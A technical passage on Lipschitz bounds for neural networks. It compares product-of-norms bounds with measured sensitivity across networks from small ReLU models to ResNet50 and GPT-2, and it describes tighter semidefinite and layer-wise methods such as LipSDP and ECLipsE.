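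Stages may also be steep at different inputs. Let both stages have one input and one output, so that directions cannot be misaligned:

$$f(x) = x + 9\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 9\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$$

$$g(y) = y - 0.9\,\mathrm{ReLU}(y) + 0.9\,\mathrm{ReLU}(y-10)$$

The first stage, $f$, has slope 10 for $x$ between 0 and 1, and slope 1 elsewhere. It maps this interval to the numbers from 0 to 10, where the second stage, $g$, has slope 0.1. Outside that range, $g$ has slope 1. The exact Lipschitz constants of $f$ and $g$ are 10 and 1, so the product bound is 10, but $g(f(x)) = x$, so the true constant of the composition is 1.

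Restricting the second stage to values the first can produce would not tighten the bound here, because $f$ produces every number. It would help if the second stage were steepest outside the first stage's range. In the robot pipeline, for example, the reasoning module may be most sensitive around a vector that the image encoder never outputs. There is no general limit on how much a connection can loosen the bound. If the first stage had slope $M$ instead of 10 and the second still undid it, the bound would be $M$ times too large.

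## Measured sensitivity and how far it lies below the bound

The product bound can exceed a pipeline's true Lipschitz constant by an arbitrarily large factor, so its value alone is a poor guide to how the pipeline behaves. The observed sensitivity is a lower bound on the constant, and the tightness ratio depends on both the product bound and how sensitivity is measured.

### Random noise

The simplest method needs only the ability to run the pipeline:

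1. Run the pipeline on an input and record the output.
2. Draw a random vector, rescale it to a chosen Euclidean length $\delta$ and add it to the input.
3. Run the pipeline again and divide the distance between the two outputs by $\delta$.
4. Repeat with many random vectors and several inputs, and keep the largest ratio.

Avant and Morgansen (2020), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions*, drew 10,000 such vectors for each perturbation size and compared the largest ratio with the upper bounds for that size. They tested a network for handwritten digits, one for small photographs, and AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier.

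Random noise rarely points in the direction that changes the output most. Suppose the output is a single number whose gradient has length 1, so that the largest ratio of output change to input change is 1 for small changes. A random direction in $n$ dimensions typically has a ratio of $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the largest ratio among 10,000 random directions is about $4/\sqrt{n}$. That is 0.14 for a 784-pixel digit and 0.01 for a colour image with 150,528 entries, so the measurement for the colour image is about 97 times too low. Drawing more directions hardly helps, because even for the digit, the chance that a random direction reaches half the largest ratio is below $10^{-48}$.

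The method works much better when the pipeline stretches many directions about equally. For a stage that copies its input, every random vector gives the exact Lipschitz constant. The method is also the right one for predicting the typical effect of sensor noise, because the noise is not chosen to lie in the worst direction either.

### Jacobian norms at data points

The spectral norm of the Jacobian at an input is the most that the network can amplify a tiny change to that input, so there is no need to guess the worst direction. Khromov and Singh compute this norm at every training point and keep the largest value. Ordinary training software computes one row of the Jacobian per backward pass, so the full matrix takes 1,000 passes per image for a classifier with 1,000 classes and seven passes per input for a controller with seven outputs. Power iteration can approximate the norm without the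 full matrix. Stopping it early can give a value that is too low, which would invalidate an upper bound but is harmless when measuring sensitivity.

On all 1.2 million ImageNet training images, the calculation takes almost as much computation as training the network, so Khromov and Singh used a random 200,000 images for ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier. To estimate how much sampling underestimates the maximum, they computed the norm for the whole training set on ResNet18, a smaller network of the same family. On average, the maximum over a random subset was too low by 21% for 50,000 images, 11% for 200,000 and 6% for 400,000.

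Comparing the outputs for every pair of data points usually gives a weaker lower bound on the Lipschitz constant than taking the largest Jacobian norm. For two distant points, the ratio of output distance to input distance averages the slope along the segment between them, so a short steep stretch barely affects it. For a small network trained on 4,000 one-dimensional signals, Khromov and Singh found a largest Jacobian norm of 19.4 late in training, but a largest ratio of 8.8 among the roughly eight million pairs.

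The Jacobian method misses jumps and steep regions that contain no data point. If a pipeline rounds a value between two stages, its Jacobian is zero almost everywhere, but a small change in the input can still move the output by a whole rounding step. The sensitivity of such a pipeline can only be measured meaningfully with finite changes.

### Searching for the worst perturbation

A search uses the result of each trial to choose the next. The usual method is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input a short way in the direction that most increases a target quantity and pulls it back if it has gone beyond the allowed distance from its starting point. Khromov and Singh ran 1,000 steps of a variant of this method on six convolutional networks of different widths, with a maximum Euclidean distance of 0.5. They did this for each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a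 dataset of small photographs in ten classes.

| Channels in first layer | Largest Jacobian norm at the original images | Largest Jacobian norm at the attacked images | Largest ratio between an image and its attacked version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148.3 | 139.5 | 118.2 |
| 7 | 633.7 | 658.0 | 507.0 |
| 10 | 756.4 | 739.0 | 601.2 |
| 20 | 172.2 | 173.1 | 140.5 |
| 30 | 123.6 | 129.1 | 102.7 |
| 40 | 106.4 | 102.1 | 86.8 |

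The attack raised the maximum by at most 4.5% and lowered it for three of the six networks. The ratios in the last column are 17% to 21% below the plain Jacobian measurement, probably because the slope is not at its steepest along the attack's whole path.

This weak result may be partly due to the attack's objective. Such attacks are normally designed to raise the classifier's loss, but an input with a high loss is not necessarily sensitive. In a 20-layer ResNet, Khromov and Singh found a correlation of only 0.03 between an image's loss and its Jacobian norm. Maximizing the ratio directly would be a better way to find a large one.

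Following the gradient can maximise the deviation from a finite change, but not the Jacobian norm of a ReLU network, because the norm is constant on each linear piece and its gradient there is zero. Scaman and Virmaux instead used simulated annealing, which moves at random and sometimes accepts a worse point to escape a local maximum. They could check the result on networks with only two inputs, where a fine grid covers the whole region. With ten layers, annealing found a largest norm of 5.8, while the grid found 17.1. Annealing also did worse than taking the maximum over the training data, which gave 10.0.

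Noise tests, Jacobians and searches all give lower bounds on the true Lipschitz constant. Each yields the ratio of output change to input change for some pair of inputs, or a limit of such ratios, and the constant is at least as large as any of them. This holds only if the inputs lie in the region of interest and the arithmetic is right.

### Dividing by the wrong noise level

Noise is often specified per coordinate. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $n$ coordinates has a Euclidean length of about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, so dividing the output change by $\sigma$ instead of this length makes the measured sensitivity about $\sqrt{n}$ times too large. The factor is 28 for a 784-pixel image and about 388 for an input with 150,528 entries.

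A stage that copies a 784-pixel image has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Noise with $\sigma = 0.01$ changes both its input and its output by about 0.28, so the correct ratio is 1. Dividing the output change by $\sigma$ instead of by the input change gives 28. This mistake is easy to notice because 28 exceeds a valid bound. If the bound is a million, 28 looks plausible, and the tightness ratio comes out 28 times too small, which makes the bound seem tighter than it is.

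The wrong division does estimate something. For small noise, the root-mean-square of the output change divided by $\sigma$ is the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian $J$:

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|Jz\|^2} = \|J\|_F$$

where $z$ has independent entries with mean 0 and variance 1. With a single output, the Frobenius norm equals the spectral norm, so the "mistake" recovers the length of the gradient that correctly scaled noise would have missed. With seven outputs it can be up to $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.6$ times the spectral norm. It is a useful estimate if labelled as such, but it is no longer a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.

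Averaging the output change over coordinates causes the opposite error, because it divides the output distance by the square root of the number of outputs. Preprocessing can cause a smaller error. Khromov and Singh divide each colour channel by a standard deviation of about 0.225 before the input reaches the network, so a sensitivity of 100 in their units is about 440 per unit of raw pixel value. The tightness ratio is unaffected as long as the bound and the measurement start at the same point in the pipeline.

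The bound and the measured sensitivity must also refer to the same output. Khromov and Singh found that adding a softmax to the end of a trained classifier greatly reduces its measured sensitivity. Dividing a bound for the class scores by a sensitivity measured on the probabilities would therefore make the ratio far too high.

### Saturation

A perturbation can be too large to measure the constant. Once the output has moved as far as it can, enlarging the perturbation increases only the denominator. The function $\tanh(100x)$ has the Lipschitz constant 100 and outputs between −1 and 1. Starting from $x = 0$:

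| Perturbation | Output change | Ratio | Apparent tightness ratio of the exact bound 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0997 | 99.7 | 1.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.762 | 76.2 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.0 | 100 |

The bound is exact in every row, but in the last row it appears to be 100 times too high. In general, if two outputs can differ by at most $D$, the ratio of output difference to input distance $\delta$ cannot exceed $D/\delta$. The apparent tightness ratio of a bound $L$ is then at least $L\delta/D$, which is above 1 whenever the bound is vacuous at that distance.

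Halving the perturbation is an easy way to check whether the measured sensitivity depends on perturbation size. If the output change also halves, its ratio to the perturbation stays the same, and the measurement is in the range where the function is nearly linear. If the output change stays the same, the ratio doubles and the output has saturated. A report of a measured sensitivity should therefore give the perturbation size, and preferably results for several sizes.

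Perturbations can also be too small. Near 1, neighbouring numbers are about $10^{-7}$ apart in 32-bit floating point and about 0.008 apart in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in large models. If the expected output change is smaller than the spacing, the computed change is mostly rounding error. It may be zero, or it may be a full rounding step. Dividing a full step by a tiny perturbation gives a ratio far above that of the function computed without rounding.

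A measurement at a large perturbation is still useful, although it is not an estimate of the Lipschitz constant. For example, an engineer who expects sensor errors of size 1 wants to know how far errors of that size move the output.

### An early comparison

In 2018, Scaman and Virmaux made one of the first systematic comparisons of the bound with measured sensitivity. They trained ReLU networks with 20 units per layer to reproduce a random smooth function of two inputs. They computed the bound by multiplying the layers' spectral norms and measured the sensitivity by grid search. With four layers, the bound was 33.0 and the measured sensitivity was 6.56, a tightness ratio of 5. With ten layers, the bound was 19,248 and the measured sensitivity was 17.1, a ratio of about 1,100. From four layers to ten, the measured sensitivity rose by a factor of 2.6 and the bound by a factor of 583.

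Scaman and Virmaux repeated the comparison for convolutional networks trained on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. A grid is impossible with 784 inputs, so the best measurement came from annealing. The ratio of the bound to this measurement rose from about 7 with four layers to about 42,000 with ten. They considered the measurements too low because of how annealing had performed on the two-input networks, so the ratios are probably too high.

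They obtained a bound of 36 million for AlexNet but had no measurement to compare it with. They left open whether the true constant is close to that bound or far below it.

### From small networks to ImageNet

Khromov and Singh made the comparison on a much larger scale. Their upper bound is again the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, with a factor of $1 + L$ for each residual block. They measure sensitivity as the largest Jacobian norm on the training data. Both quantities use the Euclidean norm.

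After training on ImageNet, the bound for ResNet50 was about 40 orders of magnitude above the measured sensitivity. The bound was already of order $10^{27}$ before training. For the last phase of training, epochs 60 to 90, Khromov and Singh fitted a power of the epoch number to each curve. The exponent was 7.3 for the bound, which corresponds to growth by a factor of about 19, and 0.49 for the measured sensitivity, which corresponds to growth of 22%. The fit for the bound is rough, but a finer set of checkpoints gave nearly the same exponent.

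Depth widened the gap in small networks too. Khromov and Singh trained fully connected networks with one to five hidden layers of 64 units on MNIST1D, a set of 40-number signals in ten classes. In the trained networks with two or more hidden layers, the bound grew roughly as depth to the power 3.3 and the measured sensitivity as depth to the power 2.0. Going from two hidden layers to five therefore made the tightness ratio about 3.3 times larger. Before training, the same change made the ratio about 13 times larger, because the bound rose only slightly with depth while the measured sensitivity fell steeply.

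Training can narrow the gap between the bound and the measured sensitivity, widen it, or leave it almost unchanged. In a network with one hidden layer of 256 units, training raised the measured sensitivity 63-fold and the bound 66-fold, so the tightness ratio hardly changed. With 65,536 hidden units, the measured sensitivity rose 40-fold and the bound only 10-fold, so the ratio fell to a quarter of its starting value. Training may have aligned the two layers, as it provably does in deep linear networks. The gap also shrank slowly late in training for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with growth exponents of 0.22 for the bound and 0.29 for the measurement. The gap grew rapidly in the deep ResNet50, where slight increases in every layer's norm multiply across layers.

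Width affects both the measured sensitivity and the product bound. In the CIFAR-10 table above, the measured sensitivity peaks at a width of 10 and falls to a seventh of that value at a width of 40. The peak lies near the point where the network has about as many parameters as there are training images. Narrower networks cannot fit all the images, and much wider ones can fit them smoothly. The product bound rose and fell in the same way in the convolutional networks. But in fully connected networks on MNIST1D, it began to rise again at large widths while the measured sensitivity did not, so the gap between them was larger in very wide networks. This agrees with the theory for random networks with one hidden layer.

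### Transformers and language models

There are many sensitivity measurements on transformers, but few come with a valid bound. Standard self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant, so Khromov and Singh could report only the measured sensitivity of their vision transformers. Yudin and colleagues computed the Jacobian norm of a whole vision transformer at every CIFAR-100 test image. They removed the first layer, which turns patches of pixels into vectors, so the norm measures sensitivity to changes in those vectors rather than in pixels. They used it to compare training methods and did not give an end-to-end bound.

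For single operations, researchers have compared bounds with measured values, and the bounds can be very close. The Lipschitz constant of softmax is 1/2, and Nair measured 0.4999 on the attention scores of GPT-2. Yudin and colleagues compared bounds with the exact norm of the softmax Jacobian at individual inputs of a large vision transformer. Their formula, which uses the two largest attention probabilities, was on average 3.5% too high. A formula that uses only the largest probability and its distance from 1 was 85% too high. Using the largest probability as the bound was too high by a factor of about 21 on average. That last bound is worst for a token that attends almost entirely to one other token. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, it gives 0.99, while the exact norm is 0.0198.

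For whole language models, the closest thing to a comparison comes from work on compression. In *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, Basu, Basu and Deb (2026) added noise to the input vectors of six models with 117 million to 8 billion parameters and followed the error from layer to layer. At each layer they divided the squared length of the error by the squared length of the hidden state, the vector that the layer passes on, and recorded the factor by which this ratio changed. The factor stayed below 1 throughout GPT-2 Small, with a maximum of 0.96, but reached 2.05 at the last layer of GPT-2 Medium. In the other four models the maximum was between 1.11 and 1.33.

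The error can grow even when the factor is below 1, because the factor measures the change in squared error relative to the squared length of the hidden state. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the factor was 0.25, but the squared length of the hidden state grew 123-fold. The squared error therefore grew about 31-fold ($0.25 \times 123 \approx 31$), and the error itself about 5.5-fold. A Lipschitz constant limits the absolute error, so the tightness ratio should use 5.5 rather than 0.25.

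Basu and colleagues also report a "norm-growth product" below 530 for models with up to 7 billion parameters, and contrast it with products of worst-case constants far above $10^{10}$. They warn that it is not a Lipschitz bound. Each factor in the product is the length of a layer's output divided by the length of its input. For a given text, the intermediate lengths cancel, leaving the length of the last hidden state divided by that of the first. The product therefore does not measure how the model responds to a change, and its small size does not support their conclusion that residual connections tighten the bounds on error growth.

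Their data allow a rough calculation for GPT-2 Small. They give Jacobian norms of about 300 to 13,000 for the attention and feed-forward blocks inside the layers. If all 22 blocks in eleven layers had the lowest value, the sum rule for residual connections would give $301^{22}$, or about $10^{54}$. The injected error grew more slowly than the hidden state, so it grew by less than a factor of 530. Dividing the first figure by the second gives more than $10^{51}$, but this is not a true tightness ratio, because the norms apply to particular texts rather than a whole region, and the error came from random noise, which probably did not point in the worst direction.

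The same problem affects the transformer of Newhouse and colleagues with the bound $10^{264}$, because the number given beside that bound is the size of its activations, not a sensitivity. *Scaling Makes It Possible*, a November 2026 paper on language models, calls exact constants for full models "computationally prohibitive" and instead uses an upper bound built from the layers' spectral norms. The derivation covers only linear layers and activation functions, so the result is not a global bound for a model with standard attention.

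### The ratios side by side

The table uses the best measurement available for each network. All the norms are Euclidean except in the row for Jordan and Dimakis.

| Network and data | Source | Bound | Measurement | Tightness ratio | Like quantities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax on GPT-2 attention scores | Nair | 0.5 | 0.4999 | 1.0002 | Yes, for one operation |
| Softmax in a large vision transformer, ImageNet | Yudin and colleagues | Varies with the input | Exact norm at the same input | 1.035 on average | Yes, for one operation at single inputs |
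| Two hidden layers, two inputs | Khromov and Singh | 389.1 | 144.2 | 2.7 | Yes |
| Small ReLU networks, digits 1 and 7 | Jordan and Dimakis | 3.1 times the exact constant | 0.58 times the exact constant | 5.4 | Yes, from averages |
| 4 layers, two inputs | Scaman and Virmaux | 33.0 | 6.56 | 5.0 | Yes |
| 5 layers, two inputs | Scaman and Virmaux | 134.4 | 7.1 | 19 | Yes |
| 7 layers, two inputs | Scaman and Virmaux | 294.6 | 6.51 | 45 | Yes |
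| 10 layers, two inputs | Scaman and Virmaux | 19,248 | 17.1 | 1,100 | Yes |
| 4-layer convolutional, MNIST | Scaman and Virmaux | 174 | 25.5 | 6.8 | Yes, but a weak search |
| 5-layer convolutional, MNIST | Scaman and Virmaux | 790 | 22.2 | 36 | Yes, but a weak search |
| 7-layer convolutional, MNIST | Scaman and Virmaux | 12,141 | 43.6 | 280 | Yes, but a weak search |
| 10-layer convolutional, MNIST | Scaman and Virmaux | 4.5 million | 107.8 | 42,000 | Yes, but a weak search |
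| ResNet50, ImageNet | Khromov and Singh | Above $10^{27}$ even before training | Largest norm on 200,000 images | About $10^{40}$ | Yes |
| GPT-2 Small, WikiText | Calculated from Basu and colleagues | About $10^{54}$ | Below 530 | Above $10^{51}$ | **No**: norms at single texts, random noise |

The ResNet50 row compares a bound for all inputs with a measurement on photographs. The comparison is valid because the bound also covers photographs, but a bound tailored to photographs could be much lower. Bose (2022), in *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks*, reports a gap of 20 to 50 times for convolutional networks on one data distribution, which is within the range for the shallower networks in the table.

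Depth accounts for most of the spread in the ratio. In Scaman and Virmaux's two-input networks, the ratio grew by a factor of about 2.5 with each added layer, and in their convolutional networks by about 4.3. Both are close to the factor of $\pi$ that they calculated for randomly oriented layers. For ResNet50, a ratio of $10^{40}$ spread evenly over 50 layers is a factor of 6.3 per layer. Ratios as different as 5 and $10^{40}$ can therefore come from similar factors per layer in networks of different depths.

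The ratio also depends on which bound is used. For the ten-layer network with two inputs, the product of Frobenius norms is also a valid bound, but at 7.3 million it would raise the ratio from 1,100 to 430,000. The choice of measurement usually matters less for deep networks. Random noise may underestimate sensitivity by a factor of 100 on an ImageNet-sized input, and averaging Jacobian norms instead of taking the maximum also lowers the estimate. Either error would account for most of the measured ratio in a shallow network with a true ratio of 5, but both are negligible when a deep network's ratio is $10^{40}$.

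### A loose bound or a missed input

A large tightness ratio has two possible causes, since

$$\frac{\text{bound}}{\text{measurement}} = \frac{\text{bound}}{\text{true constant}} \times \frac{\text{true constant}}{\text{measurement}}$$

The ratio of the bound to the measured sensitivity is the product of two factors, the looseness of the bound and the shortfall of the search, and the two can't be separated if only the ratio is known. For example, a function that rises linearly from 0 to 1 over an interval of width $10^{-6}$ and is flat elsewhere has a Lipschitz constant of one million. A thousand points drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 would all miss the steep part with a probability of 99.9%, and the Jacobian norm would then be zero at every one of them. A bound of one million is exact here, so the gap comes entirely from the measurement.

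For small networks, such as the digit networks of Jordan and Dimakis, the Lipschitz constant can be computed exactly, which shows how much of the gap comes from a loose bound and how much from measurements that missed the steepest points. For networks with only two inputs, measuring sensitivity on a fine grid is nearly as good. In the ten-layer network of Scaman and Virmaux, the highest sensitivity on the grid was 1.7 times the highest at the training points, and the bound was 1,100 times the grid maximum. The grid could have missed a very thin steep strip, but the looseness of the bound probably accounts for almost all of the gap between the grid maximum and the bound.

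For larger networks, finding a tighter valid bound proves that at least part of the gap came from a loose bound, and finding an input with a higher ratio proves that at least part came from a poor search. For the ten-layer convolutional network on MNIST, annealing raised the measurement from 38 to 108, and a refined estimate of the bound lowered the upper figure from 4.5 million to 820,000. The remaining factor of about 7,600 could have either cause.

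Khromov and Singh extended the search in several ways to see whether the measured value would rise sharply. In the two-input network, doubling the sides of the square they searched left the maximum of 144.2 unchanged. The network was steepest along the borders between classes. These borders pass close to the training points, which is why the training data alone had already given 135.8. For ResNet18, they took the 1,000 ImageNet images with the highest Jacobian norms and computed the norm at the midpoint of every pair. The norms shifted upwards by less than a factor of 2. Adding Gaussian noise to the signals in MNIST1D made no significant difference.

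These checks are good evidence about inputs that resemble the data, which is what Khromov and Singh set out to study. They are weaker evidence about the whole input space of the larger networks, because every search of those networks started from data points. Only the search of the two-input network covered a whole region. In the space of 784-pixel images, a cube with a tenth of the side length of the full range fills only $10^{-784}$ of the volume, so no amount of sampling could cover the rest. We can also trust a search method more if it has found the known maximum of a comparable network, which simulated annealing failed to do even with two inputs.

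For the largest ratios, the output range gives a stronger argument than any search. Two different digital images with pixel values between 0 and 1 are at least 0.004 apart. If the class scores of any two images differ by at most 1,000, the ratio of score difference to image distance cannot exceed 250,000 for any pair. Even if the measured sensitivity were only 1, missed images could then explain fewer than six of the 40 orders of magnitude for ResNet50. A slope of $10^{40}$ might still exist between two neighbouring images, but with scores in that range it could continue for at most $10^{-37}$, and no camera could produce two images that close together.

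## Tighter bounds for a trained network and what they cost

The product of spectral norms uses one number per layer. Other methods obtain a tighter bound from the same weights by using more information, such as the range of slopes an activation function can have, the directions that successive layers stretch, or the region the inputs come from. These methods take more computing time, which can grow exponentially with the size of the network for exact methods.

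### Why it helps to know that slopes lie between 0 and 1

The product bound holds for any activation function with slopes between −1 and 1. ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid never decrease, so their slopes lie between 0 and 1. Kuang and colleagues show the difference this makes with the function

$$f(x) = \sigma(\mu x) - \sigma(\lambda x), \qquad \mu > \lambda > 0$$

With $\mu = 3$ and $\lambda = 2$, $f$ can change at a rate of 3 + 2 = 5 if slopes can be anywhere between −1 and 1, because the first term can have slope 1 where the second has slope −1. If slopes lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible rate is 3, when the first term has slope 1 and the second has slope 0. The product bound treats $f$ as a layer with weights (3, 2) followed by a layer with weights (1, −1), and gives $\sqrt{13} \times \sqrt{2} \approx 5.10$.

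A cheap way to use this information is to split the activation function into $\sigma(v) = v/2 + r(v)$. The remainder $r$ has slopes between −1/2 and 1/2. For a network $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$, the split gives the bound

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|W_2 W_1\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\|$$

This bound never exceeds the product bound, because $\|W_2W_1\|$ is at most $\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\|$. In the example, it is 0.5 + 2.55 = 3.05. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) calls the split a loop transformation and places it between the product bound and the semidefinite methods.

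### From the slope condition to a matrix inequality

Semidefinite methods write the slope condition as an inequality about two runs of the network. Let $v$ be the difference between a unit's inputs in the two runs, and $s$ the difference between its outputs. With slopes between 0 and 1, $s$ lies between 0 and $v$, so

$$s\,(v - s) \ge 0$$

In the example, let the two values of $x$ differ by $d$. The two units' inputs then differ by $3d$ and $2d$, and the network's outputs differ by $s_1 - s_2$. The following identity proves the bound of 3:

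$$9d^2 - (s_1 - s_2)^2 = 2\,s_1(3d - s_1) + 3\,s_2(2d - s_2) + (3d - s_1 - s_2)^2 + s_2^2$$

The first two terms on the right are non-negative by the slope condition, and the other two are squares. The left side is therefore non-negative, so the outputs differ by at most $3|d|$.

The factors 2 and 3 in front of the slope conditions are called multipliers. For a candidate bound $L$, a solver looks for non-negative multipliers such that subtracting the weighted slope conditions from $L^2d^2 - (s_1 - s_2)^2$ leaves a sum of squares. The remainder is a sum of squares exactly when the symmetric matrix that represents it has no negative eigenvalues. An optimisation problem with this condition is a semidefinite program, which solvers can handle in polynomial time.

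Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues introduced this method in 2019 under the name LipSDP. Xu and Sivaranjani, in *ECLipsE* (2024), restate it in a form that reads, for three linear layers with activations between them,

$$\begin{pmatrix} I & -\tfrac12 W_1^\top \Lambda_1 & 0 \\ -\tfrac12 \Lambda_1 W_1 & \Lambda_1 & -\tfrac12 W_2^\top \Lambda_2 \\ 0 & -\tfrac12 \Lambda_2 W_2 & \Lambda_2 - F\,W_3^\top W_3 \end{pmatrix} \succ 0$$

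The symbol $\succ 0$ means all eigenvalues are positive. $\Lambda_1$ and $\Lambda_2$ are diagonal matrices with one multiplier per unit. If the inequality holds for some positive $F$, then $1/\sqrt{F}$ is a Lipschitz bound, so the solver maximizes $F$. A more general version covers slopes between any $\alpha$ and $\beta$, such as about −0.13 and 1.13 for GELU.

A variant of LipSDP with a single multiplier per layer takes less computation but can give a much looser bound. For the earlier matrices $W_1 = \mathrm{diag}(10, 1/10)$ and $W_2 = \mathrm{diag}(1/10, 10)$, with a ReLU layer between them, one multiplier per unit gives the true constant of 1, but one per layer gives about 50. The original paper also proposed a third variant that couples the units of the network. Xu and Sivaranjani cite a counterexample in which its result is below the true constant, so it is not a reliable upper bound.

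### What semidefinite bounds leave out

Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that one choice of multipliers gives the product bound. The best choice therefore cannot give a higher bound. A LipSDP bound also cannot be lower than $K$, the largest Jacobian norm over all patterns of active units. The biases cancel when one run is subtracted from the other, so the inequality must hold for every pattern, including those that no input produces.

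For networks with one hidden layer and one output, LipSDP comes close to this limit. Wang, Prakriya and Jha prove in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (2022) that its bound is at most $\sqrt{\pi/2} \approx 1.25$ times $K$. They also cite a proof that guaranteeing a smaller factor is NP-hard for the underlying matrix problem. The guarantee is relative to $K$, not to the network's true Lipschitz constant.

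The table gives the bounds for several small networks. The rescaling column uses a method described below.

| Network | True constant | Product | Best rescaling | Split slopes | LipSDP, one multiplier per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $W_1$, ReLU, $W_2$ | 1 | 100 | 1 | 50.5 | 1 |
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x) | 1 | 5.10 | 5 | 3.05 | 3 |
| 100 alternating units, staircase biases | 1 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
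| ReLU(1000x), then ReLU(−1000y) | 0 | $10^6$ | $10^6$ | $10^6$ | $10^6$ |

LipSDP removes the looseness from misaligned directions in the first row. In the last three rows, the looseness comes from combinations of slopes that never occur. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) derives further inequalities for ReLU that could make the bound tighter than LipSDP's. The versions of these inequalities for differences between runs also hold for every pattern of active units, so they can bring the bound closer to $K$ but not below it.

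In October 2026, Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler published *Lipschitz Bounds for Neural Networks Using a Two-Copy Linear Fractional Transformation*. Kuang and colleagues describe its method as an exponential-time algorithm wrapped around a semidefinite program, and they expect it to reduce some of the looseness caused by effects such as inactive units and biases. A model with two copies of the network, one per run, can include the units' actual values as well as their differences. Those values depend on the biases and determine which units are active. The method's exponential running time probably limits it to small networks.

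### Splitting the problem by layer

The LipSDP matrix has a block for every layer, and its cost rises steeply with depth. The ECLipsE method of Xu and Sivaranjani replaces the single large condition with a sequence of small ones. It starts from $M_0 = I$ and computes

$$M_i = \Lambda_i - \tfrac{1}{4}\,\Lambda_i W_i M_{i-1}^{-1} W_i^\top \Lambda_i$$

for each hidden layer $i$. The multipliers must keep every $M_i$ positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are positive. If the network has $l$ linear layers, the final bound is the square root of the spectral norm of $W_l M_{l-1}^{-1} W_l^\top$.

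Each $M_i$ defines a direction-dependent length, $\sqrt{u^\top M_i u}$, for a change $u$ after layer $i$. Kuang and colleagues show that this length never increases from one layer to the next, so at the last hidden layer it is at most the Euclidean length of the original input change. ECLipsE passes on a matrix that records which directions earlier layers can stretch, whereas the product bound passes on only a single limit on Euclidean length.

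The large inequality holds if and only if all the small ones do, so splitting it does not by itself loosen the bound. ECLipsE can still give a higher bound than LipSDP because it chooses the multipliers in order, one layer at a time. For each layer it solves a small semidefinite program that accounts for the next weight matrix, then keeps the result, even though a different choice might have been better for later layers. With a single hidden layer, the two methods solve the same problem.

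ECLipsE-Fast avoids semidefinite programs. It gives all units in a layer the same multiplier, $2/\|\Gamma_i\|$, where $\Gamma_i = W_i M_{i-1}^{-1} W_i^\top$. For $n$ hidden layers of $m$ units, the amount of computation grows as $n^4m^4$ for LipSDP, $nm^4$ for ECLipsE and $nm^3$ for ECLipsE-Fast. Doubling the depth therefore multiplies the computation by about 16 for LipSDP but only by 2 for the other two.

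Xu and Sivaranjani tested the methods on random networks with 80 units per layer and a time limit of 15 minutes. LipSDP failed at 30 layers with one multiplier per unit and at 50 layers with one per layer. ECLipsE and ECLipsE-Fast both handled 100 layers, and their bounds were close to those of the corresponding LipSDP variant wherever LipSDP finished. ECLipsE is still slow on wide networks, and took more than 30 minutes on a 50-layer network with 300 units per layer. ECLipsE-Fast took 15.63 seconds with 1,000 units per layer.

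Another way to avoid a large semidefinite program is to turn it into an eigenvalue optimisation. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) notes that this reformulation has the same optimum as LipSDP. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests, however, LipDiff, a program of this type, returned bounds 10,000 to a million times the product bound on 50-layer networks, which means the optimiser stopped far from that optimum.

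### The closed-form bounds of 2025

Syed and Hu use the ECLipsE recursion with different formulas for the multipliers. Any diagonal multiplier that keeps the next $M_i$ positive definite gives a valid bound, so a user can try several formulas and take the lowest bound.

Syed and Hu's simplest variant, ECLipsE-SN, multiplies the ECLipsE-Fast multiplier by a number $c$ between 0 and 2. Setting $c = 1$ gives ECLipsE-Fast and minimises the norm of $M_i^{-1}$, but they point out that the final bound also depends on the later weight matrices, so another value may give a tighter bound. ECLipsE-GC gives each unit its own multiplier, $2c$ divided by the sum of the absolute values in that unit's row of $\Gamma_i$. These sums need only additions, whereas ECLipsE-Fast has to compute a spectral norm. Of two further variants, one rescales the rows before summing and the other subtracts a diagonal matrix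 before taking the norm.

For $W_1$, ReLU and $W_2$, the methods give very different results:

| Method | How it chooses multipliers | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | Separately for each layer | 100 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | One per layer, $c = 1$ | 70.7 |
| ECLipsE-SN | One per layer, $c = 1.99$ | 50.1 |
| ECLipsE-GC | One per unit, from row sums, $c = 1$ | 1 |
| ECLipsE | One per unit, from a semidefinite program | 1 |

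ECLipsE-GC reaches the true constant here because $\Gamma_1$ is diagonal, so each row sum is a single entry. In a dense matrix the row sums can be much larger than the spectral norm, and ECLipsE-Fast may then give the tighter bound. Syed and Hu report that a combination of their bounds consistently improved on ECLipsE-Fast in their tests.

### Diagonal rescaling

Rescaling the units of a ReLU network can inflate its product bound without changing its function, so choosing the scales well can also lower the bound. For three weight matrices and positive diagonal matrices $D_1$ and $D_2$, the rescaled bound is

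$$\|W_3 D_2^{-1}\|\;\|D_2 W_2 D_1^{-1}\|\;\|D_1 W_1\|$$

The same bound holds for tanh and any other elementwise activation function with slopes between −1 and 1, because the slopes enter the network's Jacobian only as diagonal matrices, which commute with $D_1$ and $D_2$. Every choice of scales gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time, provided that an unfinished power iteration has not underestimated the final norms.

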